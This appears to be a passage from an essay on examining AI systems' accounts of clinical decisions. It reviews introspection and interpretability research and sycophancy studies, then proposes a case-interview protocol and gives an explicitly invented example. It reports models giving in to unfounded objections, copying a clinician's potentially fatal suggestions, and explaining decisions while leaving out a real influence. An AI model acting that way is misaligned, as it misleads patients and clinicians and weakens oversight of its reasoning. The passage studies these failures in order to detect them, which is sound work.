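Here each *x* is a feature's value on a common scale, and each *w* is that feature's weight. Suppose that Macbeth's weights are −80 for ceiling height and 50 for natural light, and that two flats differ only in these features. The first has values of 0.9 for height and 0.6 for light, which gives −72 + 30, or −42. The second has values of 0.2 and 0.4, which gives −16 + 20, or 4. Macbeth therefore chooses the second flat, which is darker and has lower ceilings.

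GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned from 50 choices by each decision-maker and never saw the weights. The researchers had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights each model had learned. The estimates correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended weights. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighed each feature. The table shows how well the reports correlated with the weights the models used.

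| What the researchers compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model, which had not seen the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further practice in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports about new decision-makers, before that practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Reports about new decision-makers, after it | 0.71 | 0.70 |

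The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random and Macbeth was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them. The first row confirms this, since the original models could hardly guess the weights. A model also could not have worked out the weights by looking back at its choices, because it made the choices and reported the weights in separate conversations.

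The reports' correlation of 0.54 with the weights means they account for about 29% of the variation in them (0.54 squared). After the models practiced on half the decision-makers, their reports on the other half accounted for 55%. Practice also improved reports about decision-makers the models had not encountered before, for whom they had to rely on their own idea of the person's preferences, such as what Jean Valjean would want in a breakfast cereal. Common sense may help with those reports, though, because the weights were no longer random.

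Plunkett and colleagues note that the trained models come close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. But the people had not practiced reporting on their choices.

The experiment also did not compare the models' reports with an outsider's. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned from the same 5,000 choices, and their reports were about equally accurate, so each could probably have described the other's weights fairly well. It is impressive that the models had learned things about their decisions that were not in the conversation, but another model that had studied the same choices might know just as much.

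*Worth the Weight* tested models on preferences that researchers had not trained into them. In the study, 436 people and several language models chose between homes that varied in six features, then reported how much weight they had given each feature. GPT-4o reported its weights significantly less accurately than people did. Three more advanced models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were at least as accurate as people. All three are now well behind the best models, which may be more accurate still.

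Even if a model is more accurate than people, it may not be more accurate than an outsider. Like an outsider, it can guess that it gave weight to size because most buyers do, and if it can still see its choices, it can calculate the weights from them. To show that it knows more, it would have to be more accurate than an observer who had studied its choices, as people were in the experiments by Morris and colleagues.

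### Clues that anyone can read

A model's report may be correct because the answer is visible in the text. For example, the sampling temperature setting controls how often the program picks a token other than the highest-scoring one, so high temperatures tend to produce stranger writing. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a model that wrote a short sentence and then correctly judged whether its temperature was high or low. The paper treats this as a "lightweight" form of introspection, because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the report.

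Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with four GPT and Gemini models, but varied the instructions. They asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence, or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low temperature after a factual one, regardless of the real setting, because they based their answers on the style the researchers had requested.

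The researchers then gave each sentence and its instructions to other models. The model that had written the sentence judged the temperature no better than the others did, and none of them beat chance. This showed that the writer had no useful information that a reader lacked. Changing the style had already shown that the reports didn't reliably follow the temperature.

Temperature, however, is unusually hard for a model to report. The program applies it after the network has computed its scores, so the network never receives the setting. The only clue available to the model but not to an outsider would be that the chosen words had low scores. A model that can't report its temperature might still be able to report that a patient's kidney function strongly influenced its decision, because the network had to process that fact.

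Singh and colleagues examined tests that do concern what the network computes. In one, other researchers had a model read short descriptions of actions, some of them immoral, such as telling a crying baby that you hate her. They gave each description one of two labels, based on the numbers the network computed while reading it. They then showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label a new one. The model did well, which looked like evidence that it could read those internal numbers.

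Singh and colleagues gave the same task to a simple classifier that saw only the numbers representing the words before the network processes them. It had no access to anything the model had computed, but it still matched or beat the model on one version of the labels. For another version, they shuffled the labels used to pick out the pattern of internal values, so that the pattern was unrelated to right and wrong. The model's accuracy dropped almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label.

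In a second test, models had to report how strongly they held a belief that the text contradicted, such as that the capital of France is Paris when the text favours Rome. Llama 3 70B chose the right label out of three 46% of the time for the belief it had learned in training and 54% of the time for the contradicting one. A classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome" scored 50% and 55%.

These controls show that passing the tests doesn't require privileged access, so the tests can't establish that models have it. The controls don't show that models lack it. The shuffled version may also be too demanding, because it requires the model to report an arbitrary, meaningless pattern of numbers. A doctor asked to report the activity of a random group of brain cells would fail, but could still tell the examiner about the X-ray department.

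Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense requires more than privileged access. The model must also represent its own states as states, much as some computer programs can describe the values they are using. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number got too large would reliably detect tampering without representing any state as a state. This distinction matters for debates about self-awareness, but an examiner can probably do without it, because a report that reliably depends on the real cause of a decision is useful whatever mechanism produces it.

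### Known habits and observed decisions

A model's report may come from general knowledge about itself rather than from observing the decision, even when no outsider could match the report. The doctor in the gout case might say, "I avoid naproxen when the kidneys are poor," which could be true of the doctor's practice in general without being why this man got colchicine. A model may likewise have learned facts about itself in training and retrieve them when asked. Plunkett and colleagues accept that their training might have taught the models to report the right weights as well as use them, without any introspection.

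If a model stores its preferences separately from its description of them, an update that changes only the preferences could make an accurate description wrong. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tested for this by repeating the experiment on open models, whose networks they could examine.

A model can learn to decide in a certain way before it can accurately describe how it decides. Early in Qwen3-32B's training, its choices already correlated 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with the weights it was using. Later in training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything.

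The researchers then built 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on the same new character. One model in each pair started from the early stage and reported badly, while the other started from the late stage and reported well. For every part of what the model had newly learned, they estimated how much it contributed to choosing (*a*) and to reporting (*b*), and compared the two sets of scores:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

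The result is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions and 0 if the two sets of scores have nothing in common. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the other task's behaviour came back. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same amount.

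The location of the preferences seems to matter too. In the model that reported well, they were five or six layers earlier, perhaps early enough for later layers to turn them into words. Qwen3-14B, which couldn't report its weights after ordinary training, did much better when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

This is good evidence that accurate reports can draw on the same stored preferences as the decisions, rather than on a separately memorised description. It can't establish that a particular model's reports do so, because the two groups' scores overlap. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", a model that produces true reports through a process unconnected to its decisions.

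However, the preferences in these experiments are habits. The models reported them in conversations where they had not stated any choice, so they had no earlier decision to recall. Knowing a doctor's habit helps predict the next prescription, but it explains a past one only if the doctor followed the habit that day.

In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report one internal value, such as how active a particular neuron had been at a particular word. After ordinary training, the reports closely matched the real values on new text. The researchers then changed the neuron's value while the model was reading. For most neurons outside the early layers, the reports hardly reflected the change. The models had learned to work out from the surrounding text what the neuron would normally do.

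Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass. A nurse who wrote down a likely pulse for each patient without taking it would have the same problem. The records would look accurate until a patient's pulse differed from what the nurse expected.

The researchers solved most of this problem by replacing the neuron's value during training and teaching the model to report the replacement. The reports also became more reliable on unfamiliar kinds of text. But the models did not learn to report neurons or layers left out of the training. Nobody knows which neurons hold a model's reasons for a prescription, so developers can't yet train it to report those reasons in the same way.

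These results make me doubt that high accuracy on ordinary cases is enough to show that a model is truly reporting its own process. The bypassing models were very accurate on ordinary text, and only tampering revealed the bypass. In Lindsey's experiments with injected words, models passed a tampering test for one simple fact, whether they had intended a word, but no study has shown a model passing such a test for the reasons behind a complicated decision.

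### Reading the internal states directly

An outsider who can read the model's internal values may know more than the model can report. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, disturbed its internal values during one of them, and asked it which one. They also trained a simple classifier to identify the disturbed sentence from the model's internal values at the end of the prompt. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, the same as guessing. By the end of that training, the classifier reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

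The classifier scored 37.2% even on an untrained version of the network. A strong disturbance evidently leaves a trace that is easy to find, so a model doesn't need a broad view of its own workings to find it. But the classifier had learned from 288 examples labelled with the correct answer. An examiner wouldn't have that advantage, because nobody has a collection of medical decisions labelled with the model's true reasons.

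Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, are an attempt to do without such labels. They put internal states into words, using two adapted copies of the model under study. One copy turns a list of internal values, *h*, into a few fragments of English. The other reads only the English and tries to rebuild the list. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy get close to the original. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

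FVE = 1 − (average squared distance between h and the rebuilt list) / (average squared distance between h and the mean list)

A score of 1 means perfect rebuilding, and 0 means the descriptions are no more useful than always guessing the mean. For three Claude models, the scores were about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can be good enough to rebuild the state and still be wrong about what the state does. In the gout case, a description might read "an older man with poor kidneys, so the model is avoiding naproxen." The second copy may need only the words about the man to rebuild the state, so the words about avoiding naproxen, which matter most to an examiner, could be wrong without lowering the score.

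The developers' results support this objection. Deleting a true claim about the text from a description harmed the rebuilding more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim that was close to the subject did more harm than deleting one that was far from it, so a false claim can still help the score if it is on topic. The rate of invented details did not fall during training. The developers tested only claims about the text, not claims about the model's reasoning, which are much harder to check. The first copy was also initially trained on Claude's summaries of the preceding text, so its descriptions may partly reflect what Claude would expect a model to be thinking.

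The developers acknowledge many of these limits, and advise users to look for recurring themes and confirm them by other means. The method has led to discoveries when used this way. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English speakers in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it was treating them as if they were Russian. This led the developers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the replies.

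*Would this change your answer?* tested whether such tools help with ordinary behaviour. A strong model read a conversation and predicted whether an edit to it would change another model's behaviour. It could also query one of three tools for reading internal states, including a natural language autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but for edits that changed the behaviour, they stated that one caused the other only 0.6% of the time.

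The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier research where developers had deliberately trained a model to hide something. A hidden aim can show up as a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, but the cause of an ordinary decision is usually already in the text. If a tool detects the concept "kidney function" and the blood result is in the note, the examiner learns little. These tools may therefore be better at revealing a hidden influence than at identifying which of several visible facts determined the decision.

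Šekrst and Geld consider intervention a better test, because it checks an explanation against what the model then does. In their example, Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Part of the network appeared to represent Texas before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that representation with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had not been using the Texas representation to reach its answer, the swap would probably not have had that effect.

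The method takes a lot of skilled work for each question, and it finds the representations using a substitute network built to imitate the original. In principle, researchers could use it on the gout case by finding the model's representation of poor kidney function, replacing it with one of normal function, and seeing whether the recommendation changed from colchicine to naproxen. They could do this without relying on anyone's account of the decision, including the model's.

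## How to conduct a case interview with an AI system

Few examiners can alter a model's internal values, so most will have to question the model and run changed cases. A leading question, such as "You chose colchicine because of his kidneys, didn't you?", can distort the answer by suggesting one. A nervous doctor may go along with it, and so may a language model. Researchers use the term sycophancy for models' tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces it partly to training that rewards answers people approve of.

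### What happens when the questioner disagrees

The most useful experiment for an examiner is in *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on 1,391 diagnostic cases. Each model read a case and ranked five possible diagnoses. A second model, playing the patient, then replied three times without adding any symptoms. When the patient expressed doubt without naming another disease, the models ended with a different leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average. When the patient asked a neutral follow-up question instead, most models changed their leading diagnosis far less often.

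High stated confidence did little to stop models from dropping a diagnosis when challenged. After neutral questions, MedGemma-27B dropped 1.9% of the diagnoses it had rated 5 out of 5 for confidence. After disagreement, it dropped 26.7% of them, and Llama-3.1-8B dropped 93.5% of its own. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the free models behind two popular chat assistants, did better than most, but each lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on examination cases when the patient insisted on a wrong but similar disease. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, so they might do better with those modes on.

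A model can also change its answer after a neutral question. GPT-5.6 Luna dropped 19.5% of its most confident diagnoses after such questions. Before attributing a change to an objection, an examiner therefore needs to know how often the model changes its answer when nobody objects.

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, found much lower rates in 1.2 million trials with five open models. When a user challenged a correct answer with a false claim, the models accepted the claim 7.0% of the time, compared with 2.5% when the claim was part of the original question. Differences in method make the gap between the two studies less surprising. Ping and colleagues asked factual questions, challenged each answer once, and counted only acceptance of the specific false claim. Manoranjan and colleagues used harder cases and three rounds of pressure, and their 65.0% includes any change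 of leading diagnosis.

In the larger experiment, the odds that a model would give in to a challenge were 2.62 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson. Models also gave in more often to a bare claim (8.7%) than to one backed by several fabricated sources (5.7%), perhaps because they could criticise the sources. An examiner is usually a doctor who says "I'm not sure about that" without citing anything, which is close to the combination most likely to make a model give in.

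A retraction is also poor evidence that the first answer was wrong. Kim and colleagues gave ten models four increasingly sceptical replies. After the first, which expressed only mild confusion, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept its diagnosis in 41% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 99%. On a separate set of research questions, GPT-5 abandoned 88% of its correct answers and only 68% of its incorrect ones. Part of that difference may come from the format, since the models tended to settle on "maybe", which is hard to argue against. These models are no longer current, but they differed so much that each new model is worth testing.

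### What happens when the questioner shares an opinion

An examiner can steer a model without challenging it. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published hospital cases, 20 times each. The models first saw each case alone, then with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do their own analysis.

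Despite that instruction, the models' lists moved towards the clinician's. The share of runs with at least three next steps in common rose from 20% to 54%. When the clinician was an expert whose list included the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often, partly by copying. When the list left out the right diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average, and GPT-4o included it 29.8 points less often.

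The misleading clinician also suggested harmful next steps. On average, the models repeated 32% of the potentially fatal ones in at least one of the 20 runs, but 5% in more than half of the runs. A single run can therefore miss a dangerous recommendation that the model makes occasionally, or make it look typical.

Lopez and colleagues also argued with the models, sometimes for the correct diagnosis and sometimes for a plausible wrong one. GPT-4o switched to the correct diagnosis in 100% of the runs where it had been wrong, and to the wrong one in 97% of the runs where it had been right, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the suggested diagnosis was correct. The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering switched less often, in about 27% and 6% of runs respectively, but their changes of answer were more informative.

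The safest way of arguing differed between models. Adding a medical rationale to the wrong diagnosis made GPT-5 without reasoning more likely to accept it (46%, against 17% for a bare assertion), but made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to (43%, against 74%). An examiner who wants to use challenges has to find out how the particular model responds to them.

### Whether clinicians notice wrong advice

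The examiner's judgement can be influenced too. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional help from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors' diagnostic reasoning scores were 14 points lower than the other doctors', after adjustment. The trial had no group that saw the wrong advice without supporting text, so it can't show how much of the difference came from a persuasive explanation.

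Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of explanations in an experiment with 257 medical students. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. On average, accuracy rose by about 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9). That gain might justify showing explanations in a clinic, but it is less useful to an examiner, whose job is largely to find the wrong answers.

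The format of the explanation also matters. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave radiologists AI diagnoses with different kinds of explanation (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 2026). When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, the radiologists followed the advice in 80.0% of assessments if it came as a differential diagnosis, a list of possible conditions. They followed it in 30.4% when it came with step-by-step reasoning and in 30.6% when it came with no explanation, so step-by-step reasoning made little difference to how often they followed wrong advice here.

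Citations may be especially persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions before and after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor had been right and the system was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the system, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the doctors themselves judged whether the citations supported the system. Some may have judged a citation supportive because they had already accepted the wrong answer.

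In an experiment on skin disease, described in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, incorrect AI help did not mislead primary care clinicians, who performed best with the AI's prediction and no explanation. Laypeople did much worse. According to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, explanations from a language model reduced their accuracy by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Medical expertise clearly helps, but doctors were misled in other studies, which is enough reason not to rely on an expert to spot a bad explanation by reading it.

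A simple remedy is to ask for arguments both for and against an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed laypeople difficult science and mathematics problems with AI answers, half of them wrong. The group that read only arguments for the answers accepted about 58% of the wrong ones, the group that read arguments on both sides accepted about 47%, and the group that saw only the answers accepted about 53%. With 25 people in each group, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Still, the method takes only one extra question and gives the interviewer another opportunity to examine the model's knowledge.

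### A good performance in an oral examination

Early tests of language models in oral examinations show that a fluent answer can establish little about a decision. In *Pioneering the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Oral Board Examinations*, Hanada, Hayashi and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 sample questions from the American Board of Anesthesiology. One concerned a 65-year-old man whose blood pressure collapsed 16 hours after heart bypass surgery, probably because fluid was pressing on his heart. The candidate had to explain how to anaesthetise him for another operation. Two of the researchers, both certified anaesthetists, judged that GPT-4 met or exceeded the passing standard on every question.

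The model's first answers were long and stiff, so the researchers asked for conversational answers of no more than 100 words. They also told the model to answer as if it were the anaesthetist looking after the patient. Its answers were then concise and resembled a candidate's.

This was good evidence of the model's knowledge, even though the judges knew they were marking a machine and anyone could find the sample questions online. It didn't show how the model had reached a past decision, because the model had never treated the man. The model spoke in the first person because it was instructed to, and an examiner who hears "I was worried about his blood pressure" from a model should remember how easily a prompt can produce that sentence.

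### The nearest things to CSR for AI

No published study appears to have used chart-stimulated recall or case-based discussion to examine an AI system. *AI-supported case-based learning in medical education* (2026), a review, describes models acting as patient, tutor and marker, with a human learner being examined.

A few projects come close to this kind of interview. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Diagnostic Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers drew teaching cases at random from a university's collection, revealed each one in stages, and asked models to give reasons for their diagnoses. But teachers had adapted the cases from those of real patients, and the models had made no earlier decision to explain. *Prospective Evaluation of Large Language Model Integration* (2026) describes eight haematology case conferences at Yale where doctors displayed two AI systems' answers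 and compared them with the experts' reasoning. The doctors did not formally compare the systems' performance.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a trial in which an expert panel reviewed 1,000 of an AI system's outputs from real encounters where it had raised a serious alert. The panel rated 91.8% of these outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. This resembles the chart review in chart-stimulated recall, without the interview.

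Other evaluators score the reasoning that a model writes. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) offers clinicians a form with seven headings, including factual accuracy, diagnostic reasoning, uncertainty and safety, each scored from 1 to 5. Under factual accuracy, a response with plausible but unsupported inventions gets 2. To get 5, it must also distinguish findings in the record from inferences and general knowledge wherever confusing them would matter. Clinicians using the form would therefore mark down a model that supports its advice with a blood result nobody recorded.

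Jiang and colleagues limit the form to "expressed clinical reasoning", meaning the quality of the written reasoning, and state that a high score is not evidence of the model's internal process. The form is new, and nobody has yet tested whether two clinicians would give the same marks. It could still be used for the first two of the four inferences, knowledge and justification.

### A proposed protocol

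The protocol below is a proposal. It combines steps that have some evidence behind them, but nobody has tested the whole.

1. Choose about 20 cases at random from the system's real use. The examiner can add cases that raised concern, but should report them separately. Variety matters because the case can affect the result more than the model does. Ping and colleagues found larger differences in sycophancy between questions than between models.

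2. Fix the version of the model and save everything it received, including hidden instructions, settings and the log of any searches. This may require the developer's help. Ping and colleagues warn that companies may change their models without notice, and *Performance of Large Language Models for Oncology Nursing Decision Support* (2026) found that public chat websites did not always display the exact version.

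3. Have two clinicians write down what they would do for each patient before they see the system's recommendation or reasons. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) suggests a similar precaution, which it describes as a hypothesis to test.

4. Question the model in the original conversation, starting with "Please tell me about this recommendation." Then ask which options it ruled out, and for the best case against its answer. Each question should go to a separate copy of the conversation, so that no question can influence the answer to another. An examiner can't do this with a doctor.

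5. Put the same questions to the model in a fresh session that contains only the patient's note and the recommendation. If a reason appears only in the original conversation, the examiner should look for its source in the text that the fresh session lacked, such as a hospital instruction.

6. Give the note and the recommendation to a different model and ask it to explain them too. Then describe the planned changes to the case, and record both models' predictions of what the first model will recommend. Nobody should run a changed case until these predictions are on file.

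7. Run the original case and each changed case about 20 times, with the original instructions. The changes should cover the facts the model cited, one at a time and together, and some facts that it did not cite. One version should change only the wording.

8. Leave challenges and leading questions until last, again in separate copies. For comparison, ask the model in other copies simply to repeat its recommendation. A leading question about a suspected influence needs a decoy, the same question about a fact that made no difference. Manoranjan and colleagues used a similar trick when their patients claimed to have invented diseases, which Gemma-3-27B accepted in half of the conversations.

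9. Score the four inferences separately, and don't add up the scores. Clinicians who have not seen the changed cases should mark knowledge and justification, because a model that predicts itself badly may still know its medicine. Somebody else should score process and future conduct from the tests.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an AI system recommends a short, low-dose course of colchicine for the man with gout from the earlier example, who has reduced kidney function and takes ramipril. According to his note, he is also a retired teacher, and a consultant had suggested colchicine in passing. The results below are invented.

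In the original conversation, the system explains that naproxen could harm the man's kidneys, particularly with ramipril. Asked for the case against its advice, it points out that colchicine can build up in the body when the kidneys are weak. It never mentions the consultant. The system in a fresh session and the second model both give much the same explanation, so anyone could have found these reasons in the note.

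The system predicts that it would have recommended naproxen if the man's kidneys had been normal and he had not been taking ramipril. The second model makes the same prediction. The examiner then runs the cases.

| Version of the note | Both models' prediction | Runs that recommended colchicine (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None needed | 19 |
| Reworded, same facts | Colchicine | 18 |
| Job deleted | Colchicine | 19 |
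| Consultant's remark deleted | Colchicine | 17 |
| Normal kidneys, no ramipril | Naproxen | 16 |
| Normal kidneys, no ramipril, remark deleted | Naproxen | 4 |

The fifth row contradicts the system's explanation, because the system still recommended colchicine when the patient's kidney function was no reason to. But kidney function did affect the recommendation. With the remark deleted, the system recommended colchicine in 17 runs when kidney function was a reason to, and in 4 when it wasn't. Either kidney function or the remark was usually enough to produce the recommendation, so an examiner who changed only one at a time might have concluded that neither had any influence.

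The examiner then asks, "Did the consultant's remark influence you?" The answer is yes in 15 of 20 copies. But when the examiner asks the same question about the man's job, which had no effect, the answer is still yes in 13 of 20, so the yes about the remark adds very little to what the runs had already shown.

The system drops colchicine in 11 of 20 copies when the examiner says "I don't think that's right", but in 1 of 20 when the examiner only asks it to repeat its recommendation. The objection therefore changes the system's answer in about half of the copies, although the examiner offered no medical argument.

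The clinicians give high marks for knowledge and justification because the system correctly described the risks of both drugs and colchicine was a sensible choice. They give a low mark for process because the explanation left out an influence that could determine the choice by itself, and because the system wrongly predicted what it would choose without the kidney problem.

A description of how the system is likely to behave in future is more useful than a mark. This system will nearly always repeat its recommendation for the same note, will probably follow a consultant's passing suggestion even when the patient's kidneys are normal, and may change its recommendation if a doctor objects. A hospital could therefore remove consultants' passing suggestions from the notes before the system reads them, or tell staff not to treat the system's agreement as a second opinion.

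One case can't show whether the system has privileged access. Suppose that across all 20 cases, with five changes each, the system predicts 78 of the 100 results correctly and the second model predicts 76. The system's predictions are fairly good, but a difference of two is not convincing evidence that it has information about its decisions that the second model lacks.

### What the protocol costs and misses

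The example uses 120 runs for the six versions of the note, 80 for the challenges and leading questions, and about 15 for the neutral questions and predictions. Twenty cases would therefore need roughly 4,300 runs, which would cost $430 at an assumed price of 10 cents each. People's time would cost far more. If two clinicians each spend 45 minutes on a case, and somebody needs an hour to write and check the changed notes, 20 cases take 50 hours. A hospital would also need a secure way to run real patients' notes thousands of times, and would have to repeat at least part of the work when the developer updates the model.

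A smaller version would still be worthwhile. If there is money for only a few steps, saving the full input and running the changed cases are probably the best use of it, because neither depends on the system's account of itself.

Twenty runs can reveal only large effects. The standard error of a proportion *p* over *n* runs is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model recommends colchicine 80% of the time, the standard error over 20 runs is 9 percentage points, so the measured rate could easily be off by 18 points. The drop from 19 runs to 16 in the example could be due to chance. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 250 runs of each version.

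The protocol will also miss any influence that nobody thinks to test. The examiner in the example tested the consultant's remark because it looked suspicious, but might never have tested the order of the drugs in the hospital's list or the date at the top of the note. Like other counterfactual tests, the protocol can't distinguish internal methods that always lead to the same recommendation.

The most serious gap in a small set of case interviews is that it can miss rare failures. If the clinicians find no dangerous recommendation in 20 random cases, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, since a system with that rate would pass 20 cases in a row about one time in twenty. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 cases. At that scale, a hospital would do better to have clinicians check only the recommendations, and keep the full interview for a small sample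 and for the cases that worry them.
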